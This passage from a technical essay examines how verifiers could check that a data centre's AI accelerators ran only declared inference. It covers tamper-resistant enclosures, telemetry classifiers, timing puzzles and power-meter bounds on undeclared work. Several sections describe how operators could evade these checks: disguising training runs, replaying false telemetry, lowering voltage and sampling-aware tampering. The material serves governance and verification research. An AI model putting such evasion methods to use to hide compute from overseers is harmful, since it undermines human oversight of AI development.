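A chip can also return false results without being attacked. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) cites studies of large computer fleets in which about one core in a thousand gave wrong arithmetic without raising an error. (A core is a part of a processor that can run instructions by itself.) If these defects occurred independently, a server with 128 cores in its main processors would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one bad core. We can't apply the same rate directly to accelerators, which have a different kind of core, but the paper notes that they can have such defects too.

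Attestation does not catch these silent errors, because the right program on a defective core still gives wrong results. If the defect corrupts the computation of the digest, the digest will almost certainly match nothing on the verifier's list, and an honest operator will appear to be cheating.

A wrong result does not prove cheating, because a faulty chip can also produce one, and a cheater can blame the chip. Rerunning the work on a different chip can help determine the cause. Alpay and Başaran computed the same matrix products on two cards of the same model, and for kernels that always give the same result, the outputs matched in every bit. When they introduced a fault on one card, the outputs no longer matched.

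Rerunning the work on the same card is less reliable. In another test, Alpay and Başaran added the same fault to one step of a language model's arithmetic on every run. Comparing the runs did not reveal the fault, but comparing the output with a separately computed reference showed an error about 100 times larger than normal rounding error.

They also tried to provoke silent errors using only a renting customer's access, through workloads that made the power draw swing sharply and through prolonged heat. Neither method caused any. They conclude that the risk comes from the occasional defective part or from an attacker with greater privileges. An operator has those privileges, so the verifier should be able to remove and test any chip the operator blames for a mismatch. The two sides could also agree beforehand how many mismatches to tolerate.

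### Sealing the accelerator in with its own inspector

In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or flexHEGs, which would address several of these weaknesses together. The receipt-issuing chips described in the first section come from a later version of this proposal.

Each accelerator would sit in a sealed enclosure with all its memory and a second, open-source processor. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator would pass through this second processor, which could count operations, encrypt and sign results, or block work that breaks an agreed rule. If sensors detected an attempt to open the enclosure, both chips would erase their secrets and the accelerator would permanently disable itself, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. The connection between the accelerator and its memory would be inside the enclosure,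 out of reach of the kind of device used in the 2025 studies.

An agreed number of parties would have to sign each firmware update, so that no government could change the rules alone. Petrie and colleagues also want owners to be able to return to a basic set of rules that is permanently approved, which would stop the other parties from using updates to impose ever tighter restrictions.

The main alternative spreads protection across the chip in thousands of small security blocks, each of which can shut down part of the circuit. Ansari explains that the blocks provide redundancy but are each physically exposed. Each block has about 40,000 transistors, which may also be too few for the circuits needed to resist attacks that analyse power use or disturb the voltage. An enclosure lets designers put all their effort into one barrier, but that barrier becomes a single point of failure. Nobody has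 published how much the accelerator would slow down if a second processor handled all its traffic.

Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security modules would be good enough for agreements between states. Chip companies rush to release products before their competitors, which compromises security testing, and buyers can rarely judge how secure the products are. Aarne and Petrie would prefer an open design that rival countries develop together.

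If the countries can't cooperate that closely, each of two blocs could make its own security processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one would be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. Both blocs would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs, which they could put inside two enclosures, one from each bloc. Aarne and Petrie accept that this would cost more, and give a rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's price as an example of a tolerable increase.

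Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want a seal that the other could not defeat. Aarne and Petrie would not have the blocs build each other's security processors, because a hidden flaw there might let one bloc restrict the other's computing.

For some checks, a verifier can use its own equipment, such as a power meter outside the server or a computer for re-execution, instead of relying on the operator's chips. The operator then has to trust the verifier's equipment enough to let it into the data centre or send it secret data. For re-execution, Shavit proposed using a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

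### Evidence of tampering, or proof against it

Ansari argues that verification hardware does not have to be unbreakable. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines accounts of nuclear material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images, so a state that cheats is likely to leave evidence. For companies and well-funded private groups, tampering only has to cost more than compliance. A state with a specialised laboratory could defeat the protection on a single chip, but opening and probing thousands of chips one by one would be implausibly expensive.

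Aarne and Petrie point out that an operator who wants to get around rules on AI development would have to compromise many chips. This also helps the verifier, because inspectors can look for altered chips in a random sample. If 1,000 of a data centre's 10,000 chips were altered, examining about 30 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. With 100 altered chips, the inspectors would need to examine about 300 for the same chance, and with ten, about 2,600. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine, and if they miss some, they need a larger sample.

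The objection to this standard is that states will find ways to tamper without leaving evidence. The memory studies support this objection, at least for servers on sale now. Ansari's point about expense applies to laboratory work on individual chips, but an operator with 10,000 accelerators, eight to a server, would have only 1,250 servers to tamper with. Even if the operator bought a separate $1,000 device for each server, the total would be $1.25 million, and at three minutes per server the work would take about 63 hours. A stolen key is a number, so an inspector who examined the chip a month after the theft might find nothing wrong with it.

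A seal could close this gap if it covered the memory from the factory onwards and inspectors could tell the original seal from a copy. But Aarne and Petrie concede that physical defences are a much less established science than cryptography. Inspectors may also discover a broken seal too late. Since 10,000 A100s could reach the EU's threshold in 37 days, an operator inspected every three months could finish a forbidden model and copy it elsewhere before the next inspection.

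Whether evidence of tampering is enough depends on what the operator wants and what it would lose if caught. It is a reasonable standard for the covert adversary Shavit assumes, who needs many chips and wants to appear compliant. It offers little protection against a state willing to be caught once the model is finished, or when opening a single chip is enough to steal a secret.

### What is available now

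Commercial chips can already sign quotes, within the limits their manufacturers set. Ansari also rates physical inspection of data centres as possible today. Routine audits that include short-notice visits and destructive tests of sampled chips are further off. Ansari cites Brundage and colleagues, who judge this level of assurance "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

Some technology for sealing chips is close to the market. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, AMD has announced a family of adaptive chips with a second piece of silicon bonded to the back. This second piece senses physical attacks and stops the chip from starting if someone tampers with the piece or removes it. AMD expects to have samples in the second half of 2027, and cautions that "tamper-resistant" does not mean tamper-proof. The chips are meant for uses such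 as defence systems and data-centre networking, and do not replace accelerators like the A100 or B200.

FlexHEGs are at an earlier stage. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described an effort to build a demonstration unit from standard parts for less than $5,000. The unit was not meant to meet all their security requirements. They were confident that some version would work, but uncertain how secure it could be. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, estimate that a mature prototype would take a three-year programme and about $30 million. Both helped originate the proposal, and they wrote the essay to argue for funding it. Ansari cites a longer estimate for on-chip mechanisms in general, of 18 months to four years of development by leading chip companies and another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Even then, these mechanisms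 would not help the verifier of our server, because the operator has had the server's eight A100s for years.

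## Telling what kind of work a chip is doing from its readings

The eight A100s in our server cannot attest to their software, but they report their power draw, temperature and memory use, and a verifier can attach its own sensors to the external cables. These readings do not include prompts, weights or program code. They may still help a verifier check the claim that the server ran inference and did no training, because training and inference use the hardware differently.

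### How computation leaks out of a chip

A chip uses power whenever its transistors switch. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, a survey of ways to extract secrets from power draw, give the standard formula for this part of the power:

*P* = *αCV*²*f*

Here *α* is the fraction of time the transistors spend switching, *C* is the capacitance of the circuit (how much charge it stores per volt), *V* is the supply voltage and *f* is the clock frequency. A smaller current also leaks through the transistors when nothing switches.

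The data affect how many transistors switch. If a register holds the number 1 in fp16 and the chip overwrites it with our weight of 3.140625, eight of the 16 bits change. If the chip writes the same number again, no bits change and the step uses slightly less power. Attackers use this difference to find encryption keys. They guess part of the key, predict how many bits would change at each step if the guess were right, and keep the guess whose predictions best match the recorded power. According to Sanjaya and colleagues, researchers have also used power readings to recover machine-learning models' inputs and architectures, as well as the individual instructions a processor ran.

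Outsiders can also detect the side effects of power draw. Nearly all of the power becomes heat, and the current produces a magnetic field around the cables. A 2022 study by Maia and colleagues, cited in Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), found that the magnetic field around a graphics chip's power cable reveals how a neural network's layers are arranged.

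A sensor does not always need to be near the chip. Arefin and Serwadda (2024), in *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights*, built a small device that plugs into a computer's USB or HDMI port and measures current up to 350,000 times a second. The ports share a power supply with the graphics chip, so a sudden rise in the chip's power draw briefly disturbs the power at the port. From these disturbances, they could identify which family of neural network the chip was running, or which video clip it was rendering. They present this mainly as an attack, but note that such a device could also detect unwanted programs, because software on the computer can't easily tamper with it, which is a property a verifier would also want.

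An operator may worry that sensors like these would leak its model's weights. According to Computer Architecture Today, the blog of an association of computer architects, side channels have revealed models' architectures, but none that exist today can reliably recover billions of weights. Taking readings less often reduces the risk further. At 40% of capacity, an A100 performs about 125 trillion operations per second, so one reading per second averages out the effect of any individual number.

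### Nine readings a second

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether readings taken once a second are enough to detect training. They used nine values that NVIDIA's standard management software reports: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the connection to the rest of the computer. Collecting these values at that rate does not noticeably slow the chip.

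They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, including both memory sizes of the A100. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were neither, such as physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They count 162 different workloads, although their category totals add up to slightly fewer.

Rahman and Tajdari cut each recording into overlapping 30-second windows and computed 166 statistics for each window, such as the average power, the rate at which memory use grew, and whether the power rose and fell at regular intervals. They then classified each window with a random forest, which in this case was a collection of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the statistics. The trees differ because the method builds each from a random selection of the training examples, and the forest combines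 their results.

Patterns over time are more informative than a single number because training repeats a cycle. The chip processes a batch of data, works out how to adjust the weights, adjusts them and starts again. Rahman and Tajdari also looked at a single number, the operations a program performs for each byte it moves from memory, and found that 101 of 286 non-training configurations fell within the range typical of training. One of the closest matches was a language model reading a prompt.

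The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of windows. It recognised 98.9% of the windows recorded during AI training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. No run supplied windows to both the data used to fit the classifier and the data used to test it, so the classifier could not score well by memorising a run. Accuracy was almost the same with five-second windows.

The classifier also worked on unfamiliar chips. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it scored 100% on every model except the B200, for which they report both 99.4% and 99.8%. It had already seen many of the same programs on other chips, so this test varied the chip more than the work. Classifiers trained on only one chip model were much less reliable, and those trained on a consumer chip were often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips.

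The biggest gap in the data for our server is that Rahman and Tajdari did not test inference for many users at once, which is what the operator says the server was doing. When many people use a model, prompts arrive at irregular times and the software groups them into batches. The rate at which the classifier mistakes this for training might be higher or lower than 3.06%.

### Why most alarms could be false

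About 62% of the runs in the study were training, and 97% of the classifier's alarms were correct. In a data centre that declares only inference, training should be rare or absent, so a much larger share of the same classifier's alarms would be false.

| | Flagged as training | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other work | 303 | 9,597 | 9,900 |
| Total | 402 | 9,598 | 10,000 |

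Only 99 of the 402 alarms are correct, or about one in four. The windows without an alarm are more informative, because only one of the 9,598 contains training, assuming the operator has not disguised it.

Even if the windows did not overlap, our server would produce 2,880 per chip in 24 hours, or 23,040 across all eight chips. If the operator were honest, the study's error rate would still result in about 705 false alarms a day. The verifier therefore can't treat one alarm as evidence of cheating.

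The verifier could look for long runs of alarms rather than single ones, since a useful amount of training takes much longer than 30 seconds. But false alarms may also come in long runs, because a program that resembles training but isn't will probably do so for as long as it runs. The verifier could also raise the classifier's confidence threshold for an alarm, which would reduce false alarms but miss more training. An alarm is probably most useful as a reason to check more closely, for example by re-executing some of the work that the operator declared for those minutes.

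### When the operator disguises its training

An operator that wants to train secretly will try to disguise the chip's readings. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises that exploited the classifier's weaknesses, then retrained the classifier with the disguised runs as examples. They tried 20 families of disguise, including evening out the chip's activity, using less memory, imitating other programs, mixing training with inference and spreading the work over several chips.

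The original classifier, trained only on undisguised work, missed some disguises entirely. Once it was trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. To test how well it would catch new disguises, Rahman and Tajdari also left out one family of disguises at a time, trained the classifier on the rest and tested it on the missing family. For the 18 families that did not require access to the classifier, it detected 95.2% on average, with a low of 59%. It detected at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips, because chips that train together exchange data in a distinctive pattern.

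In the last round, the opponent could examine the classifier from the round before and design disguises against it. Some of these escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After retraining, the classifier detected an average of 87% across eight variants of one unfamiliar family and 43% across three variants of the other. These averages do not limit how well another disguise might work, and the opponent never got to examine the retrained classifier. Rahman and Tajdari say that more rounds are needed to find out whether an opponent who can examine the classifier can always win. A verifier therefore has good reason to keep its classifier secret, although this would make it harder for the operator to challenge a false alarm.

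The disguises were also limited to changes that a developer can make in PyTorch, so Rahman and Tajdari did not test opponents who write their own kernels, as a large AI company could. However, disguises can increase power use elsewhere in the computer, which the chip's own readings do not show. On one desktop computer, they compared the chip's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall. The rest of the computer drew 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 watts with several of the disguises, because they kept the main processor busy.

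### Three times the work per token

Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics favours the verifier. For each token, inference needs only a forward pass, with one multiply-add per weight. Training adds a backward pass, which works back through the layers from the error in the output. For each weight, the backward pass does one multiply-add to find how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the previous layer, and another to find how the error depends on the weight itself. It therefore takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference. An operator can move or reduce this extra work but can't train without it.

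However, the argument compares equal numbers of tokens, and a power meter does not count tokens. The operations our operator declared are enough for inference on about 600 million tokens or training on about 200 million, and if the energy per operation is similar, both would use similar amounts of electricity. To tell them apart, the verifier would need a separate count of tokens, perhaps from an attested program or from the amount of text that passed through the server's network connection. If the count was only 200 million but the server had used enough energy for inference on 600 million, the verifier would have a reason to investigate.

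The factor of three can also shrink. In a common method called LoRA, the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. The backward pass then skips calculating how the error depends on each frozen weight, so it takes about as much computation as the forward pass, and the total is about twice that of inference. Mixing training with inference reduces the difference further. If one token in 20 is for full training and the rest are for inference, the total is only 10% higher than for inference alone. The family of disguises that the classifier detected 43% of the time combined LoRA with this kind of mixing.

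Such mixing uses most of the chip's time for work that does not train the model, and Rahman and Tajdari conclude that it would be uneconomical for the largest models. That conclusion is less reassuring if the operator has customers who pay for the inference anyway, or only wants to adapt an existing model.

The energy argument also explains less of the classifier's success than it seems to. In the version Rahman and Tajdari would deploy, one random forest decides whether the work is AI, and a second separates training from inference. They leave average power and other absolute levels out of the second forest's inputs, partly so that it will work on different chips. That forest therefore has to rely on the shape and rhythm of the readings, which an operator can change more easily than the number of operations.

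### When the counters may be false

All these results require the chip's readings to be genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say a real system would need a protected path from the counters to the monitoring program, signatures on the readings, and attestation of the monitoring program itself. Our A100s have none of these protections, so the operator could replace the readings from a day of training with readings recorded during real inference.

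In a follow-up project on Manifund, a site where donors fund research, Rahman acknowledges that an operator could feed the classifier false readings. He plans to monitor graphics cards with a thermal camera, microphones, magnetic sensors and a coil that senses current. If these external sensors provide enough information, the verifier would not need the chip's own reports, but it would still have to stop the operator from tampering with the sensors.

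*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the operator may have altered both the server's software and the chip. The verifier sends puzzles to the chip and times the answers with its own clock. A chip that is busy with other work takes longer. One type of puzzle is to find a number whose hash falls below a given value, which thousands of threads can search for in parallel. Another is a long chain of squarings that the chip must do in order. A third is a set of large matrix multiplications for the tensor cores. Each puzzle includes fresh random numbers, so the operator can't prepare the answer in advance.

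Monfared and colleagues ran the puzzles on T4 and H100 chips that were also running language models. The models delayed the puzzle answers, and larger models generally caused longer delays. The matrix puzzles were delayed mostly by work on the tensor cores, where most AI arithmetic takes place.

Monfared and colleagues also developed a test of what is in the chip's memory. The verifier fills a large part of the memory with random data, which the operator cannot compress. At unpredictable times, the verifier asks for a hash of the data combined with a new random number. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection, which delays the answer. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds. The delay appeared when they loaded a model with 72 billion weights, which pushed part of the random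 data out of the chip's memory.

These tests show how busy a chip is but not what kind of work it is doing, because the approved model would delay the puzzles just as a training run would. They could be more useful for checking the 60% of capacity that our operator says was unused, since an idle chip should solve the puzzles quickly. Even then, the operator could pass the puzzles to an identical chip elsewhere, a limit that Monfared and colleagues accept. Continuous puzzles also use power and slow down honest work, and the memory test occupies memory that the operator may need. Monfared and colleagues leave choosing thresholds to future work and give no rates of false alarms or missed cases, so we can't directly compare their results with the 98.2% that Rahman and Tajdari report.

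### Reading more detailed counters

If the verifier can trust the chip's counters, it can also use more detailed readings. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) checks claims about a model's size using counters that record what each kernel did, such as how many bytes it loaded. The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, tests this on three chip models, including the H100. When a provider claims that its model has at least a certain size, the program looks for a smaller model that would fit the same readings, and accepts the claim if it finds none. This would help a customer who suspects that a provider has substituted a smaller model.

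Reading these counters slows the computation greatly because the software that does it is meant for debugging. Rahman and Tajdari report that it adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so an answer that normally takes two seconds would take between 26 and 108. The verifier could use it on an occasional sample but not on a whole day's work. Reading the counters also conflicts with attestation on newer chips, since NVIDIA disables detailed profiling in confidential mode.

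Detailed counters also let the verifier check for a specific program instead of assigning a general label. *ShadowScope* (2025) describes comparing a kernel's behaviour with a reference from runs known to be good. The method is meant to protect kernels from attack, but it could also suit a verifier that has a copy of the operator's declared program. The verifier could run that program on its own A100, record the readings, and check whether the server's readings match. This is a narrower task than recognising every possible kind of training, although the reference would have to allow for ordinary variation between chips and between users' prompts.

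### What "training" leaves open

Even a correct label leaves out most of what a regulator would want to know. In Rahman and Tajdari's study, training an image classifier on a standard set of small pictures got the same label as training language models with up to 70 billion weights. The label does not identify the model or show how much training took place, so the amount of work has to be estimated separately. It also does not show what the data was about or what the training was for, because these hardly affect the readings.

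The label "inference" has similar gaps. It does not show that the server ran the approved model, and it can be correct even when the server is helping to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model's weights. The operator could generate the answers on our eight A100s and adjust the weights on another server. Every reading from the A100s would then correctly indicate inference, so the two sides would have to agree in advance whether "trained nothing" allows this.

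## How much undeclared work a power meter can exclude

Electricity use might help a verifier determine how much work a chip did, which a label such as "inference" does not specify. Every operation takes energy, so a server that does more work than its operator declared should use more electricity than the declared work needs. The verifier can measure the server's electricity use with its own meter on the power cable.

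Baker and colleagues list "off-chip analog sensors", which include such meters, as one of six layers of verification that could each eventually check compliance alone, partly because it may be possible to add them to existing chips such as our A100s. The verifier would use the sensors to estimate the total amount of computation, and the operator would have to account for nearly all of it with declared work. They also warn that there is no simple way to work out a chip's rate of computation from its power draw. In the study of power draw introduced in the first section, Kimpson and colleagues (including Baker) calculate how much undeclared work could go unnoticed even with a perfect meter.

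### Why equal power can mean unequal work

Kimpson and colleagues model a chip's power as *P* = *rF* + *P*₀, where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation, and *P*₀ is the overhead. Even if we know *P*₀, we cannot determine both *F* and *r* from a meter reading. Suppose the power remaining after overhead is 219 watts. The chip could be doing 100 trillion operations per second at 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, or 199 trillion at 1.10 picojoules each. Kimpson and colleagues measured both of these energies per operation on an A100 that was multiplying fp16 numbers.

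The formula for switching power in the previous section, *αCV*²*f*, explains why the cost varies. If a chip completes *N* operations in each clock cycle, it does *Nf* operations per second, and dividing the power by this rate gives

*r* = *αCV*² / *N*.

The clock frequency *f* cancels out, so a faster clock does not directly change the energy per operation, although it usually needs a higher voltage. The operator can influence every remaining term in the formula.

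Kimpson and colleagues measured how much energy an A100 used per operation when multiplying matrices with 2,048 rows and columns. They tested every combination of five number formats, two data locations and six sets of values. Each matrix multiplication takes 2 × 2,048³, or about 17 billion, operations, so they divided the energy it used by that number.

| What the operator can change | Why it affects the energy | Highest cost ÷ lowest cost |
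|---|---|---|
| Number format | An fp32 operation switches more circuitry than an int8 operation | 13.5 |
| Values multiplied | Fewer bits change if the values are all zero or very similar | 1.88 |
| Location of the data | Fetching data from main memory takes more energy than fetching it from the chip's cache | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage | Energy rises with the square of the voltage | about 1.5 (estimated) |

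Each ratio compares cases that differ only in that one respect. Across the combinations, the energy used ranged from 0.786 picojoules for int8 zeros to 19.5 for fp32 numbers chosen to change as many bits as possible. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the chip's clock or voltage, so they estimated the last ratio from published figures. If the voltage can vary by 10% either way, the energy varies by a factor of (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5.

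The low figure for data location probably does not apply to our server. Multiplying large matrices reuses each number many times, so fetching the numbers accounts for little of the energy. Memory speed usually limits how fast a language model generates text, and Kimpson and colleagues expect location to matter much more for that kind of work.

### From energy to a bound

The verifier knows the total energy and the number of declared operations. It should raise an alarm only if the total is more than an honest operator could have used, which is the declared work at its highest possible cost plus the highest possible overhead. If the declared work and the overhead in fact took as little energy as possible, the operator could spend the difference on undeclared work without causing an alarm. The number of undeclared operations is therefore at most

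[(*r*_high − *r*_low) × declared operations + range of overhead energy] / *r*_undeclared,

where *r*_high and *r*_low are the highest and lowest costs of a declared operation and *r*_undeclared is the lowest cost of an undeclared one.

Kimpson and colleagues divide this by the chip's capacity, the number of operations it could do in the same period in the declared format, to get *β*. If *β* is 1, the meter cannot rule out undeclared operations equal in number to the chip's full capacity. If the operator declares a share *h* of capacity, the energy limit becomes *sh* + *b*, where *s* is (*r*_high − *r*_low) / *r*_undeclared, and *b* is the range of overhead energy divided by the energy needed to fill the whole capacity with the undeclared operations that use the least energy.

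There is also a time limit. The declared work takes up at least a fraction *h* of the period, which leaves 1 − *h* for anything else. If the undeclared work uses a format that runs *γ* times as fast, at most (1 − *h*)*γ* will fit. The undeclared work has to satisfy both limits, so

*β*(*h*) = min[*sh* + *b*, (1 − *h*)*γ*].

More declared work loosens the energy limit, because the energy that work should have taken is less certain, and tightens the time limit, because less time is left. The worst case for the verifier is where the two limits meet.

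Each fp16 operation in the experiment used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. To find the energy used by an undeclared operation, Kimpson and colleagues added increasing amounts of extra work to a fixed declared task and measured how fast the total energy rose. An average over the whole run would have been too high because it includes power that the chip draws anyway. Each extra operation used about 0.53 picojoules for int8 and 0.77 for fp16. To be cautious, they used the lower ends of the statistical ranges, 0.51 and 0.76. The overhead varied from 62.9 watts for a cold chip to 96.2 watts just after heavy work, and allowing for a 5% error in the readings widened the gap between the two to 41.2 watts.

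With fp16 declared work and int8 undeclared work, these values give

*s* = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14

*b* = 41.2 watts / (0.51 picojoules × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26

*γ* = 624 / 312 = 2.

The limits meet when 2.14*h* + 0.26 = 2(1 − *h*), which gives *h* = 0.42 and *β* = 1.16. If the undeclared work is also in fp16, *s* falls to 1.43, *b* to 0.17 and *γ* to 1, and the worst case is *β* = 0.66 at *h* = 0.34. Kimpson and colleagues think someone secretly training a frontier model would be more likely to use fp16 or bf16, because they do not consider int8 viable for that.

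The bound of 1.16 is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy undeclared work can all occur together, and that the chip reaches its published peak speeds. At the speeds Kimpson and colleagues reached, the bound would be 0.91. When they ran undeclared work on an A100 to find out how much could pass the energy check, the most they achieved was 0.41, with declared work taking up about 22% of capacity. The formula gives 0.72 for that case. The true worst case is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is about as much work as our operator declared for the whole day.

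### A day's electricity for eight chips

Our operator declared 40% of the server's fp16 capacity. The energy limit is 2.14 × 0.4 + 0.26 ≈ 1.11 and the time limit is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so *β* is the smaller of the two, 1.11. The server's capacity for the day is 2.16 × 10²⁰ operations, so the meter cannot exclude up to about 2.4 × 10²⁰ undeclared operations.

At the measured energy per operation, the declared 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations could use between 26 and 52 kilowatt-hours. Uncertainty about the eight chips' overhead widens that 26 kilowatt-hour range by about 8. The verifier therefore has to tolerate 34 kilowatt-hours that it cannot assign to any particular work, which is enough for 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations at 0.51 picojoules each.

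The power meter lowers the limit on undeclared int8 work by only about 7%. Without it, the unused 60% of capacity has room for at most 2.6 × 10²⁰ int8 operations, as calculated in the first section. The meter does not lower the limit for fp16 work at all, because the energy limit is 75% of capacity and the time limit is already 60%. That leaves room for 1.3 × 10²⁰ fp16 operations, enough to train a model with 70 billion weights on about 300 million tokens.

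These figures treat the server as eight copies of the single chip that Kimpson and colleagues tested. Kimpson and colleagues do not offer a formula for several chips, because the operator can choose how to divide the work among them. A meter on the server's power cable would also measure the main processors, memory and fans. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured a whole server with eight H100s, which drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle and typically 7.92 kilowatts when training a model with about 13 billion weights. When they stress-tested the accelerators, stressing the main processors as well added about 460 watts. For our server, just 110 watts of extra uncertainty about the overhead would make the energy limit looser than the time limit, so the meter would exclude nothing, even for int8.

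A job's settings also affect its energy use. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on the same pictures. Training took 26 hours and 123 kilowatt-hours when they processed 512 pictures at a time, and 5 hours and 30 kilowatt-hours when they processed 4,096. A verifier who knew the model and the pictures but not the batch size could misestimate the electricity used by a factor of four.

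Placing the meter closer to the chips would remove some of this uncertainty. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data centre, while precise readings from each chip might require changes to the servers and thousands of sensors. Inspectors would also have to check for hidden power cables and backup generators that bypass the meters, and they could compare the readings with the heat the cooling system removes. The operator could open a random sample of the meters to check that they record only what the two sides agreed.

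### What each extra observation is worth

Kimpson and colleagues also calculate how far the bound falls when the verifier knows more or can assume more. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column gives the formula's result for our server.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst-case *β* | Undeclared operations not excluded at *h* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in fp16 | 1.16 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
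| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-execution at the operator's clock speed and voltage | 0.34 | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much as the language-model layers tested | 0.071 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| The chips were never in a cold, unloaded state | 0.059 | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |

Even the first row requires more than a power meter, because the verifier must also confirm the format. Otherwise, it would have to allow for declared operations that use anywhere from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules each.

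For the second row, the verifier runs the declared work on its own A100 and measures the energy, which removes most of the uncertainty about *r*_high and *r*_low. Kimpson and colleagues assume a remaining difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation between the two machines. This is reasonable for chips of the same model, because their measurements on several A100s agreed to within 2–3%. If the verifier's hardware were less similar and the difference were 0.2 picojoules per operation, the bound would be about 0.54.

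Re-execution helps only if the verifier also knows the clock speed and voltage of the operator's chips. Otherwise the operator could run the same work at a lower voltage, use less energy than the verifier expects, and spend the difference on undeclared work. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that without this information, re-execution would leave the bound almost unchanged, at about 1. The chip could attest to its clock speed, the data centre could lock it, or an antenna near the rack might detect it from the chip's radio emissions. The verifier could then look up the voltage in the chip's voltage–frequency table. None of these methods is ready to use.

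The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from assuming that the operator would want to run useful work. The undeclared operations that used the least energy in the measurements were multiplications of zeros, which are useless. Kimpson and colleagues therefore took one layer of a trained language model, converted it to int8 and ran it on real text in two configurations. The more efficient one used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times the energy used for zeros. But they do not claim that all useful work takes this much energy, and an operator who found a kind that takes less could run more undeclared work than the table suggests.

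The last row narrows the range of overhead from 41.2 to 31.3 watts, because a chip that works all day cannot have the overhead of a cold one. Overhead accounts for about 70% of what remains. If the verifier could measure overhead directly, the bound would fall to about 0.030.

The difference between the top and the bottom of the table matters most for large data centres. If each of 10,000 A100s had the same bound as the chip in the experiment, an operator with a bound of 1.16 could do 10²⁵ undeclared operations, the EU's threshold for training, in about 32 days, while a bound of 0.059 would extend this to about 630 days. A meter could contribute a lot to verification, but mainly after other methods have established what the declared work was and how the chips ran it.

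All these numbers come from one model of chip in one computing cluster. Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from the chip's own counter instead of an external meter, and NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for that counter on the A100. They took the 5% allowance from the documentation for older chips. The clock stayed within about 3% of its middle value throughout the main experiment, but a real operator could change it much more. An external meter would also measure losses in the power supply. Correcting for these factors would probably make the bound looser.

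Baker and colleagues suggested that it might be possible to predict a chip's energy efficiency with small errors "for any given workload". The results only partly support this hope. Re-execution on similar chips seems to achieve it for declared work, but the verifier does not know which workload to model for undeclared work.

### Counting chip-hours

Baker and colleagues also consider counting the hours that each chip was active, which is easier to measure than operations. The verifier assumes that the declared work ran efficiently, calculates how many hours it should have taken, and asks the operator to explain the rest. Our server has 192 chip-hours in a day. At peak speed, the declared work would take 77 of them. If the best software can reach only half the peak speed, it would take 154. If the best possible speed is 40% of the peak, it would take all 192, leaving no free time even though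 60% of the peak capacity is unused.

The best possible speed is hard to estimate. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. If the verifier expects 40% but the operator has written software that reaches 60%, the operator can finish what looks like 24 hours of declared work in 16 and have eight hours left over. If the verifier expects too much, an honest operator will have hours it cannot explain.

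Agreeing on which operations to count matters most for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a training run declared as 10²⁵ operations when the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. An operator could report the lower number in good faith. Inference does not normally repeat calculations this way, so the problem hardly affects our server.

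### What the pattern over time adds

The bound so far uses only the day's total energy. In Kimpson and colleagues' model, knowing how power rises and falls during the day does not tighten it, because the energy per operation and the overhead can vary freely from moment to moment. But a verifier can use the pattern recorded by an external meter to look for training, much as the classifier in the previous section used the chip's own readings.

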